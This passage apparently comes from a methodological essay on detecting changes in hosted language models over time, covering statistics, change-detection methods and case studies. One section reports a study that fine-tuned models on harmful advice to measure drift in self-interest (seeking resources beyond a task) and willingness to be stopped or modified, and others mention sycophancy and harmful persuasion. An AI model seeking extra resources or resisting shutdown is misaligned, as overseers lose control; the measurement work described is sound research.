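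That change is small compared with the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. But the mistake tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which made progress look faster. METR published its January doubling times before the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

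### Re-grading or running the model again

Because METR still had the results, it could correct its curves and test other ways of drawing them without running any model again. In one check, it counted Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes. This lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit those failures.

Outsiders can do the same kind of reanalysis if a tester publishes the results, as METR does. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

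Stored outputs are enough if the change affects only grading, such as a corrected answer key, a new judge or a different scoring formula. The tester needs to run the old model again if the change affects what the model reads or can do, such as new questions, reworded prompts, different tools or a longer answer limit. A new grader can't recover the part of an answer that an old limit cut off. Replacing the program that plays the user in a conversation test also means running the model again, because the model would receive different replies.

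METR's January revision removed 15 tasks and, for 13 others, changed only the estimate of how long people need. These changes required only recalculation. But the revision also added 73 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, so stored results might not apply to 113 of the 228 tasks in the new suite. Where only the scoring code had changed, METR could rescore an old model's work if it had kept the files the model produced.

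METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 with new evaluations of public models, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. The researchers' standards could rise over time, as those of Arena's voters seem to have. If METR keeps the 2026 designs, it can later mix them with designs from newer models and have the same people score them all without knowing which are new.

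## Telling a real change from run-to-run variation

Two waves will give slightly different scores even if the model and the test stay the same, because the model draws its answers at random. A null test measures this variation by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. A difference between an old wave and a new one is weak evidence of a real change unless it is clearly larger than this noise.

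Run-to-run variation can be surprisingly large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a test in which a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted 40 hard maths and programming problems twice at a temperature of 0.7. It solved nine of them in only one of the two attempts. Kaplan also had an AI judge rate two sets of answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two ratings for each prompt had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, but the average difference was only −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A biased judge can still be used for this kind of test because it applies the same standards to both samples.

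A null test that runs both samples through the same software can't reveal a fault in software that only the new model will use. Kaplan therefore added a second check, generating answers with a faster serving method that, in theory, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Any difference beyond noise had to come from a mistake in the set-up, and the check exposed two during development.

The old model's scores are also noisy, and that noise affects every later comparison with them. If the first wave scores unusually high by chance, all later waves look worse. When Kaplan sampled the reference model once per prompt in a pilot, about half the variance in each comparison was common to all the comparisons. Sampling it twice and averaging reduced the common share to 12%. This is another reason to store several answers per prompt from the first wave.

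### Spreading the repeats over time

Samples from a single afternoon can't show how much a model's performance varies over days or weeks. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.63 with no long-term trend. But the scores seemed to follow daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variation over time and moved the expected score by up to 0.14 between the best and worst times.

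The size of these cycles is uncertain. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten answers would vary by about 0.08 from sampling alone. The researchers also picked the strongest cycles from the same data they used to measure them, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, but they could not check this. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports fairly stable averages for GPT-4.1 over five days, which is too short to reveal a weekly cycle.

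Spreading the repeats out is a cheap precaution either way. Suppose the score shifts from one session to the next with a standard deviation of *τ*, and individual answers within a session vary by *σ*. The average over *k* sessions of *n* answers each then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}$$

Collecting more answers within a session reduces the error from variation between answers, but not the error from variation between sessions. If the standard deviation is 0.26 between answers within a session (*σ*) and 0.03 between sessions (*τ*), a hundred answers in one session give a standard error of 0.040, while ten answers in each of ten sessions give 0.028. The tester should spread sessions across different hours and all seven days of the week, and use the same schedule in every wave.

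### A fall from 80 to 74 per cent

Suppose a model passes 160 of 200 prompts in one wave and 148 in the next. A tester who has only the two pass rates must treat the waves as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

The fall of 0.06 is 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

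Now suppose the tester also has the result for each prompt. The model lost 20 prompts that it used to pass and gained 8 that it used to fail. The other 172 came out the same both times, so they say nothing about whether the model got better or worse. If the model hasn't changed, each of the 28 prompts that switched was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 is

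$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{28}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.036$$

That is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the uncertainty about which prompts a wave happened to include. METR's task-by-task comparison of its two software systems is more sensitive for the same reason.

The pass rates alone don't show how strong the evidence is. All three of these records would give 80% and then 74%:

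| Prompts lost | Prompts gained | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.18 |

A larger test can make up for missing records. With 1,000 prompts, the same fall would be 3.2 standard errors even without pairing. But a tester can't send another 800 prompts to an old model that has been retired. Storing the result for each prompt in the original test would have taken almost no effort.

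### Rewordings of one question

Testers often ask a question in several ways to check that the result doesn't depend on the wording. The answers to these paraphrases tend to change together, so they don't count as independent questions. If each question has *m* wordings, and the changes in their results have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average change grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

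Suppose the 200 prompts above were 40 questions in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same question. The factor is then 3, so the test is only as informative as one with 67 independent prompts. The fall from 80% to 74%, which was 2.3 standard errors with pairing, is now only 1.3. The *p* of 0.036 no longer holds either, because the 28 switches were not independent.

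The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. A program randomly draws 40 questions from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all five wordings of each, and recalculates the difference. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote each of his main questions in six ways and found that correlation between answers to the different versions increased the variance up to threefold. Repeated answers to one question are also correlated. He points out that a well-known evaluation of misaligned models has only eight questions, so it provides only eight independent pieces of evidence however many answers a tester collects. Rare behaviour requires large samples even when replies are independent. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a misalignment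 rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a tester would need about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

### Testing many things at once

If nothing has changed, a tester who runs independent tests on 20 behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result needs a *p* below 0.0025. The *p* of 0.036 in the example would fail with only two tests, where the threshold is 0.025. The tester therefore has to report how many behaviours they checked, including those that showed no change.

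Researchers can also use one set of data to find a possible change and new data to confirm it. Kaplan first tested a model that he had trained on harmful advice for seven kinds of behaviour. The combined score hardly moved, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions on self-interest, and the fall shrank to 12 points. Some shrinkage is common, because when a behaviour is chosen for its large change, part of that change was probably due to chance.

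Repeating a test many times raises the chance of a false alarm. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A monitoring programme can use a stricter threshold for each weekly test, or combine the evidence from successive weeks with a method designed for repeated testing.

### When a tester may say "no change"

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small, so a claim that a model hasn't changed needs an equivalence test. The tester first decides how large a change would matter, say 5 percentage points. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5, any change is probably smaller than that. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large fall and one against a large rise.

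Suppose the model in the example passes 80% of the 200 prompts in both waves, but 10 prompts that passed in the first wave fail in the second, and 10 that failed now pass. The paired interval runs from −3.7 to +3.7 points, so the tester can rule out a change of 5 points but not one of 3. With only the two pass rates, the interval would run from −6.6 to +6.6 points, and the tester couldn't rule out even a 5-point change.

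A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. When Kaplan checked the faster serving method on a Llama model, the ratings fell by 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, but every drop in it is smaller than 0.3 points, which he had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

Ruling out smaller changes requires a narrower interval, and halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts. Kaplan estimates that about 70 prompts would measure the average difference in ratings to within 0.2 points, 220 to within 0.11 and 1,100 to within 0.05.

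### Drift in known doses

Kaplan's October 2026 study combines most of these methods. To find out how small a change in a model's tendencies a test could detect, he created changes of known strength. He trained copies of two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He compared them with a copy trained only on correct advice to separate the effects of harmful advice from those of extra training.

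One set of 30 questions measured self-interest, meaning whether the model would seek resources or access beyond what its task required. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Every model answered each prompt twice, and another language model classified the replies.

In null tests across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when relabeling replies, and it contributed only 2–16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness, so adding questions would improve the test far more than using a better classifier.

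Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with it off, and 8 to 11 for Llama, which has no reasoning phase. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. By the same rule, the 200-prompt test above could reliably detect only a fall of about 7 points or more, so it would often miss a real fall of 6.

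The most striking result concerns reasoning. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
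| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, Qwen with reasoning on passed an equivalence test that limited any change in self-interest to about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower and produced harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on. Measurements of the model's internal activity matched the results without reasoning, and placed the model 71% of the way to the state it reached with entirely harmful training.

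In a separate run at the 75% dose, allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5. Misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer was rare, so the model did not seem to be planning harmful answers and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, because the training examples contained none. He also thinks reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. He hasn't tested either explanation directly.

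Several limitations make the exact figures less certain. The unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is too little to explain a 30-point gap, but the equivalence result does not allow for this variation. Kaplan chose his 5-point reference for equivalence when planning the study but did not formally fix it before taking the measurements. Most doses had only one training run, and both models are small.

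If an archive contains only answers given with reasoning on, a tester who finds no change can conclude only that the model's behaviour with reasoning on has stayed the same. Answers with reasoning on and off are worth collecting while the old model is still available, especially since some providers change the default reasoning setting between models.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

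Paired tests look for changes in a behaviour that the tester has chosen to score. Other tests check for any change in a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced an influential test of this kind that needs only two sets of answers to the same prompts, one of which can come from an archive.

Their test counts how many positions two answers have in common, token by token or character by character. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one. With *S* for the average similarity between answers to the same prompt, the distance between the sets is

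$$D = S_{\text{old,old}} + S_{\text{new,new}} - 2S_{\text{old,new}}$$

The tester can use a permutation test to find out how large *D* could be by chance. This involves mixing the old and new answers, repeatedly dividing them at random into two groups, and recalculating *D* each time. The *p*-value is the share of random divisions that give a *D* at least as large as the original.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per set of prompts. Answers from 11 of the services differed from those from Meta's published weights.

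*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the method less dependable. The method detected compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and its detection rate was often little higher than its false-alarm rate. Different serving software could also produce a large distance between copies of the same model. A tester should therefore try the method on a known change, such as a compressed copy of an open-weight model, before relying on it to find an unknown one.

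A tester who has a frozen copy of an open-weight model can also use its token probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the hosted service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the hosted answer among the local ones by probability. If the hosted and local answers come from the same distribution, every rank should be equally likely.

Monitoring can cost very little when the provider returns token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test averages each token's log probability over several requests, then uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two dates. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared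 with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The test could detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, although it was less sensitive to fine-tuning that adds a small set of weights.

Over more than four months, one study monitored 189 services and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None was confirmed. Two of the providers the researchers asked would not share details, and two others didn't reply. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

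Tschisgale and Wulff detected no change in the GPT-4o snapshot they studied, over a period that included the same months. This is some evidence against a lasting replacement of the model, but it doesn't rule out daily cycles, because their method compares one full day with the next.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity without log probabilities by finding border prompts, where two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same token.

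When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore use five such prompts and collect three answers to each. The chance that an unchanged model gives three matching answers on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

They found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 services. In an earlier set of 53, which they monitored for 23 days, they identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. Researchers using the method have to find the prompts while the old model is still running. The method works best at a temperature of zero, which some of the newest models don't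 offer.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them with a saved baseline. It combines evidence over successive checks, so checking repeatedly doesn't inflate the number of false alarms. The method makes no assumptions about log probabilities or tied tokens.

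In controlled tests, the monitoring system immediately detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it raised an alarm about a service run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Small change it has detected |
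|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Sets of answers from both dates | Under $1 per set of prompts | One round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the provider | 14 cents a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border prompts | Temperature at or near zero, and prompts found in advance | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning |
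| Stability Monitor | A saved baseline of short answers | 800 short requests per check | A temperature change of 0.1 |

### When a detected change matters

The most sensitive tests detect many changes that users would never notice. A new server can slightly shift a model's token probabilities through rounding alone. Log-probability tracking also flagged one change that affected only how the service displayed its tokens, not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. They argue that any systematic change can affect reproducibility and that providers should disclose it.

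Weight compression shows that a detectable change may or may not matter. Model Equality Testing is good at detecting a common 4-bit format. When Kaplan compressed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to that format, the judged quality of its answers stayed within 0.3 points of the original on the seven-point scale. Compression to 3 bits lowered scores by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step maths. Gao and colleagues likewise found only a moderate relationship between the distance from the original model and the change in accuracy on programming tasks (*R*² = 0.39).

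These tests can also miss a change that matters. A new filter that blocks a few dangerous requests wouldn't change the answer to "x", and a one-token test could miss a shift toward shorter answers. Even a close match doesn't prove that the weights are the same, as *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cautions about its own method of identifying the models inside coding agents.

Cheap monitoring is therefore most useful for deciding when to run the full test. A tester could check a model every hour for a few dollars a year and run an extra wave of the full test as soon as a check flags a possible change. The paired comparison can then show whether the behaviour under study has changed, and the time of the flag narrows the search for a cause.

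## Finding which change caused a difference in behaviour

Once a difference is clearly larger than noise, the tester has to find its cause. The usual method is to list every possible cause, then rule out as many as the records and new runs allow.

| Possible cause | Record that would rule it out | Run that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Several stored answers per prompt from each wave | A null test that gives much smaller differences |
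| Altered test | Matching hashes for the finished prompts, settings and test code | One grader re-marks both sets of answers, and a frozen control model scores the same in both waves |
| Replaced weights | Matching file hashes or attestation reports | None from outside, if only the provider holds the weights |
| Changed serving | The same engine, options and hardware in both waves | The frozen weights behave the same on both set-ups |
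| New system prompt or filter | Complete prompts and filter versions from both waves | The same prompts with the filter off, which usually only the provider can try |
| Routing by user | The model, account, plan and region behind every call | The same prompts from several accounts and regions in the same hour |
| Changed web content | Saved queries and search results | The same prompts with search switched off, or with the saved results replayed |

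A tester can often account for noise and for changes in the test, routing and web content without the provider's help. Including a frozen open-weight model in every wave as a control helps to identify the effect of changes in the test. Suppose a hosted model's score falls by 6 points between two waves and the control's falls by 4. The control hasn't changed, so its fall must come from the test or from noise, and a change in the hosted model would explain only about 2 points of the hosted model's fall. This assumes that changes in the test affect both models equally, but a corrected answer key, for instance, could help a strong model more than a weak control.

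The remaining causes are new weights, changes to how the model is served, and a new system prompt or filter. The provider controls all of these and may change several in one release.

### What the answers alone can't show

Facchini uses "version drift" for cases where the provider keeps the same model behind an identifier but delivers it differently, for example with a new filter. He uses "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces, redirects or removes the model. He argues that an outsider who has only the answers can't distinguish an unannounced replacement from version drift.

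Suppose a model refused 2% of questions about medicines last year and refuses 10% now. The provider may have retrained it, added a sentence to the system prompt or installed a filter. Or it may have left the old model unchanged and started sending one question in ten to a stricter model that refuses 82% of them, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%. A larger sample would measure the current refusal rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of these changes caused the increase.

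Bayes' rule shows what kind of evidence would help. If *R* is a replacement, *V* is version drift and *A* is the new set of answers, then

$$\frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(V \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(A \mid V)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(V)}$$

If both causes could easily have produced the answers, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and the tester should be no more confident of either cause than before. The tester needs observations that are much more likely under one cause than the other.

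Token counts can help identify what changed. If every old prompt now uses exactly 40 more tokens, the provider has probably added a fixed piece of text. If long prompts have gained more tokens than short ones, the provider has probably changed the tokenizer, which usually means a new model. Identically worded refusals on unrelated subjects suggest a filter, because a model that draws its answers at random would normally vary the wording. OpenAI's system fingerprint is much less useful, because it changed constantly even under dated model names.

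### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known dispute about a changed model was over GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people who already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money took the result as proof.

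But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any maths. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argue that GPT-4 had changed its default guess and that neither version had been any good at the task.

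Chen and his co-authors then revised their test to include 500 composite numbers as well as 500 primes. They also compared prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that asked only for an answer.

| Version | Accuracy with step-by-step prompt | Accuracy with answer-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 49.6% | 50.5% |
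| GPT-3.5, June | 76.2% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, which all but guarantees a score of about 50% when half of them are prime. It also left out the reasoning that the prompt requested, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. The reasoning also disappeared when the researchers asked how many "happy numbers" were in a range, a puzzle that involves repeatedly adding the squares of a number's digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10.

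The March version's 84% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that it guessed "prime" even for composites. The discrepancy probably comes from which composites were tested. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 pass that filter. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy ones, such as 16,450, when it wrote out its steps. The June version didn't use this skill, which is much narrower than being able to test any number for primality.

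Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust much more often through cheaper fine-tuning. A model may have a capability but not use it in response to a particular prompt, so the June version's failure to reason step by step doesn't show that it couldn't. To show that it had lost a capability, the researchers would have had to try a range of prompts that got it to write out its steps and find that it still failed. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

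In the study's programming test, the June version of GPT-4 often added text around its code. The researchers counted this as a failure because the answer no longer ran without editing. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. Their criticism is fair if the question is how well GPT-4 programs, but a company whose software ran the answers directly would still have had a fault to fix.

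The study gives stronger evidence about the cause of the difference than about a change in capability. A fall of 33 points on 1,000 questions is about 17 standard errors. Kaplan notes that the researchers also measured how often a version's answer changed when a question was repeated, which was only 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Because the March and June snapshots had separate names, the researchers could send both the same questions. The difference can therefore be attributed to the snapshots, though not to any particular step in OpenAI's training.

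### One GPT-4.1 snapshot, a year apart

The cause is harder to find when results change under a single fixed name. Facchini ran his investment test on the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026. Each time he made 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles. The prompts were byte-identical both times, so rewording can't explain any difference.

He measured the effect of each founder characteristic with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts:

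$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{elite}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more on average in 2025 (*d* = 0.47) and about €13,000 more in 2026 (*d* = 0.37). Facchini ran the same prompts again five weeks later and got a *d* of 0.38. The table shows five of the nine effects he tested.

| Effect on the investment (*d*) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
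|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave *p* = 0.005, so chance alone would rarely produce changes this large across the whole set. The individual effects that changed are much harder to identify. Facchini's strict analysis treated the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as independent and corrected for testing nine effects. None of the nine changes was significant on its own, and the corrected *p* for the elite-university effect was 0.585. When he treated every call as independent, it was 0.029, and the changes for French names and both foreign-university comparisons were also significant.

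The strict analysis is the right one for predicting how the model would treat founders with other names. The analysis of individual calls is more relevant to whether the answers to these exact prompts changed, because an unchanged model should respond to each name as it did before. But that analysis assumes that nothing else varies from day to day, and each wave covered a single day. The September and October 2026 waves matched closely, which is some evidence that daily variation was small. The September wave ran on a Monday and the October wave on a Sunday, so a weekly cycle is unlikely to explain the fall.

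Other models in the study changed more in those five weeks. The elite-university effect for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that was significant even in the strict analysis. The effect for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, although it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of its September run. Anthropic announced no change that would explain Claude's result, and the returned model name stayed the same. Facchini retested each model only once, so he can't tell whether Claude changed or whether its results often vary this much. Nobody knows how often GPT-4.1's effects change by 0.1, either, but more waves before its shutdown in January 2027 would help establish that.

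The 2025 records don't include a returned model name, but this probably doesn't make them unusable, since Facchini's code requested the dated snapshot. The answers offer a little more evidence that the model was GPT-4.1. They included 128 different amounts in 2025, close to GPT-4.1's 117 and 118 in the two 2026 waves, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol gave only 17 or 18. But two of the other 2025 models gave 105 and 149 different amounts, so the count alone can't confirm which model answered.

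*Hypotheses formed after the data.* Facchini acknowledges that he had already collected both waves when he hypothesised that the effects would change. Someone who has seen the results can easily choose the comparison that looks best, even without meaning to, so the *p* of 0.005 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A joint test of all nine effects leaves less room for this than picking one of them would.

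Even if the change is real, its cause is unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Such a change could explain the result, but OpenAI doesn't give dates for them, so Facchini can't check whether one came between his waves. He claims only that the output returned for the identifier has changed.

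### A steady snapshot and a reversed alias

Another dated OpenAI snapshot, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, gave nearly the same results when retested. In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira and Garcia (2026) gave it the same 164 programming tasks in April or May 2026 and again in August. It passed 93% the first time and 92% the second, with one task changing from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate ran from −4 to +1 percentage points.

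In June, they had re-run just 30 of the tasks, deliberately including many that the model had failed. The pass rate rose from 63% to 77%, which seemed to show a change. But a failed task can only stay the same or improve, so some rise was likely even if the model hadn't changed. A tester who re-runs only the surprising results from an old wave will have the same problem.

This result doesn't contradict Facchini's, because it covers a different model over only a few months and uses a different kind of test, programming tasks with a right answer. A model could start giving French founders less money and still solve all the same programming problems, so a dated snapshot may be stable enough to support some claims but not others.

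An alias can change much more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, and GPT-5 graded each reply for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. They compared their results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, that used the same 14 opening prompts.

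Both runs used the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, it showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October the balance was reversed. Results for chatgpt-4o-latest were about the same in both months, which makes it a useful control, even though OpenAI could have updated it as well. If a change in the simulated user or the grader had caused the reversal, the scores for 4o would probably have changed too.

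Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour can differ dramatically even when the model, interface and version remain the same, but their evidence doesn't show that the version did. OpenAI said the alias pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. A new snapshot is therefore the most natural explanation, although a new filter or system prompt could also have contributed. A dated identifier in the records would have made the conclusion more precise.

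The study also shows that test results can depend on how testers access a model. OpenAI says chatgpt-4o-latest gives developers ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, but human graders gave it a harmful-behaviour score of 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might transfer sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and the researchers found no indication that the API did the same. If testers had used the API for an August wave and ChatGPT for an October wave, they could have mistaken this difference for a safer new model.

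The cause of a change in behaviour is easier to find when each model version has its own name. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while the researchers were designing the test, but the researchers had results for three named versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On subjects such as committing physical violence, the newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers can reasonably attribute such a large drop to the change of version, although they tested the versions on different dates and a new filter could have contributed. They also suggest that their own research partly caused the drop. Only Google could confirm this, because outsiders can't learn from testing a model why the company changed it.

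### Causes that providers disclosed

In the following cases, the provider explained what had happened, so we can ask how much an outsider could have worked out alone.

| Incident | Provider's explanation | What outsiders could have inferred alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes unusually agreeable, April 2025 | A training update gave too much weight to users' short-term approval | Something changed and then changed back within days |
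| Claude gives some people worse answers, August and September 2025 | Serving faults affected some requests | Some calls went wrong while others didn't |
| Claude Fable 5 returns after its withdrawal, July 2026 | Anthropic added a safety filter and left the weights unchanged | Any new refusals began with the relaunch |
| gemini-3.7-flash changes, October 2026 | Google sends its requests to gemini-3.8-flash | The old name now gives the same answers as another model |

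OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update is useful evidence, because a behaviour that appears after an update and disappears when the provider withdraws the update is unlikely to come from a change in users or in the test. But a new system prompt could have produced the same pattern, so outsiders needed OpenAI's account, which Ristea and Mavroudis summarise, to know that the cause was in the training.

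In its September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic blamed infrastructure faults, one of which had sent some requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. Averages can hide a fault like this. Suppose a fault affects 10% of requests and cuts their pass rate from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls only to 76%, a drop that a test of a few hundred prompts would probably miss. Timestamps and account details for each call might show that the failures cluster among particular users or at particular times. An outsider could then suspect the routing, but still couldn't identify the fault.

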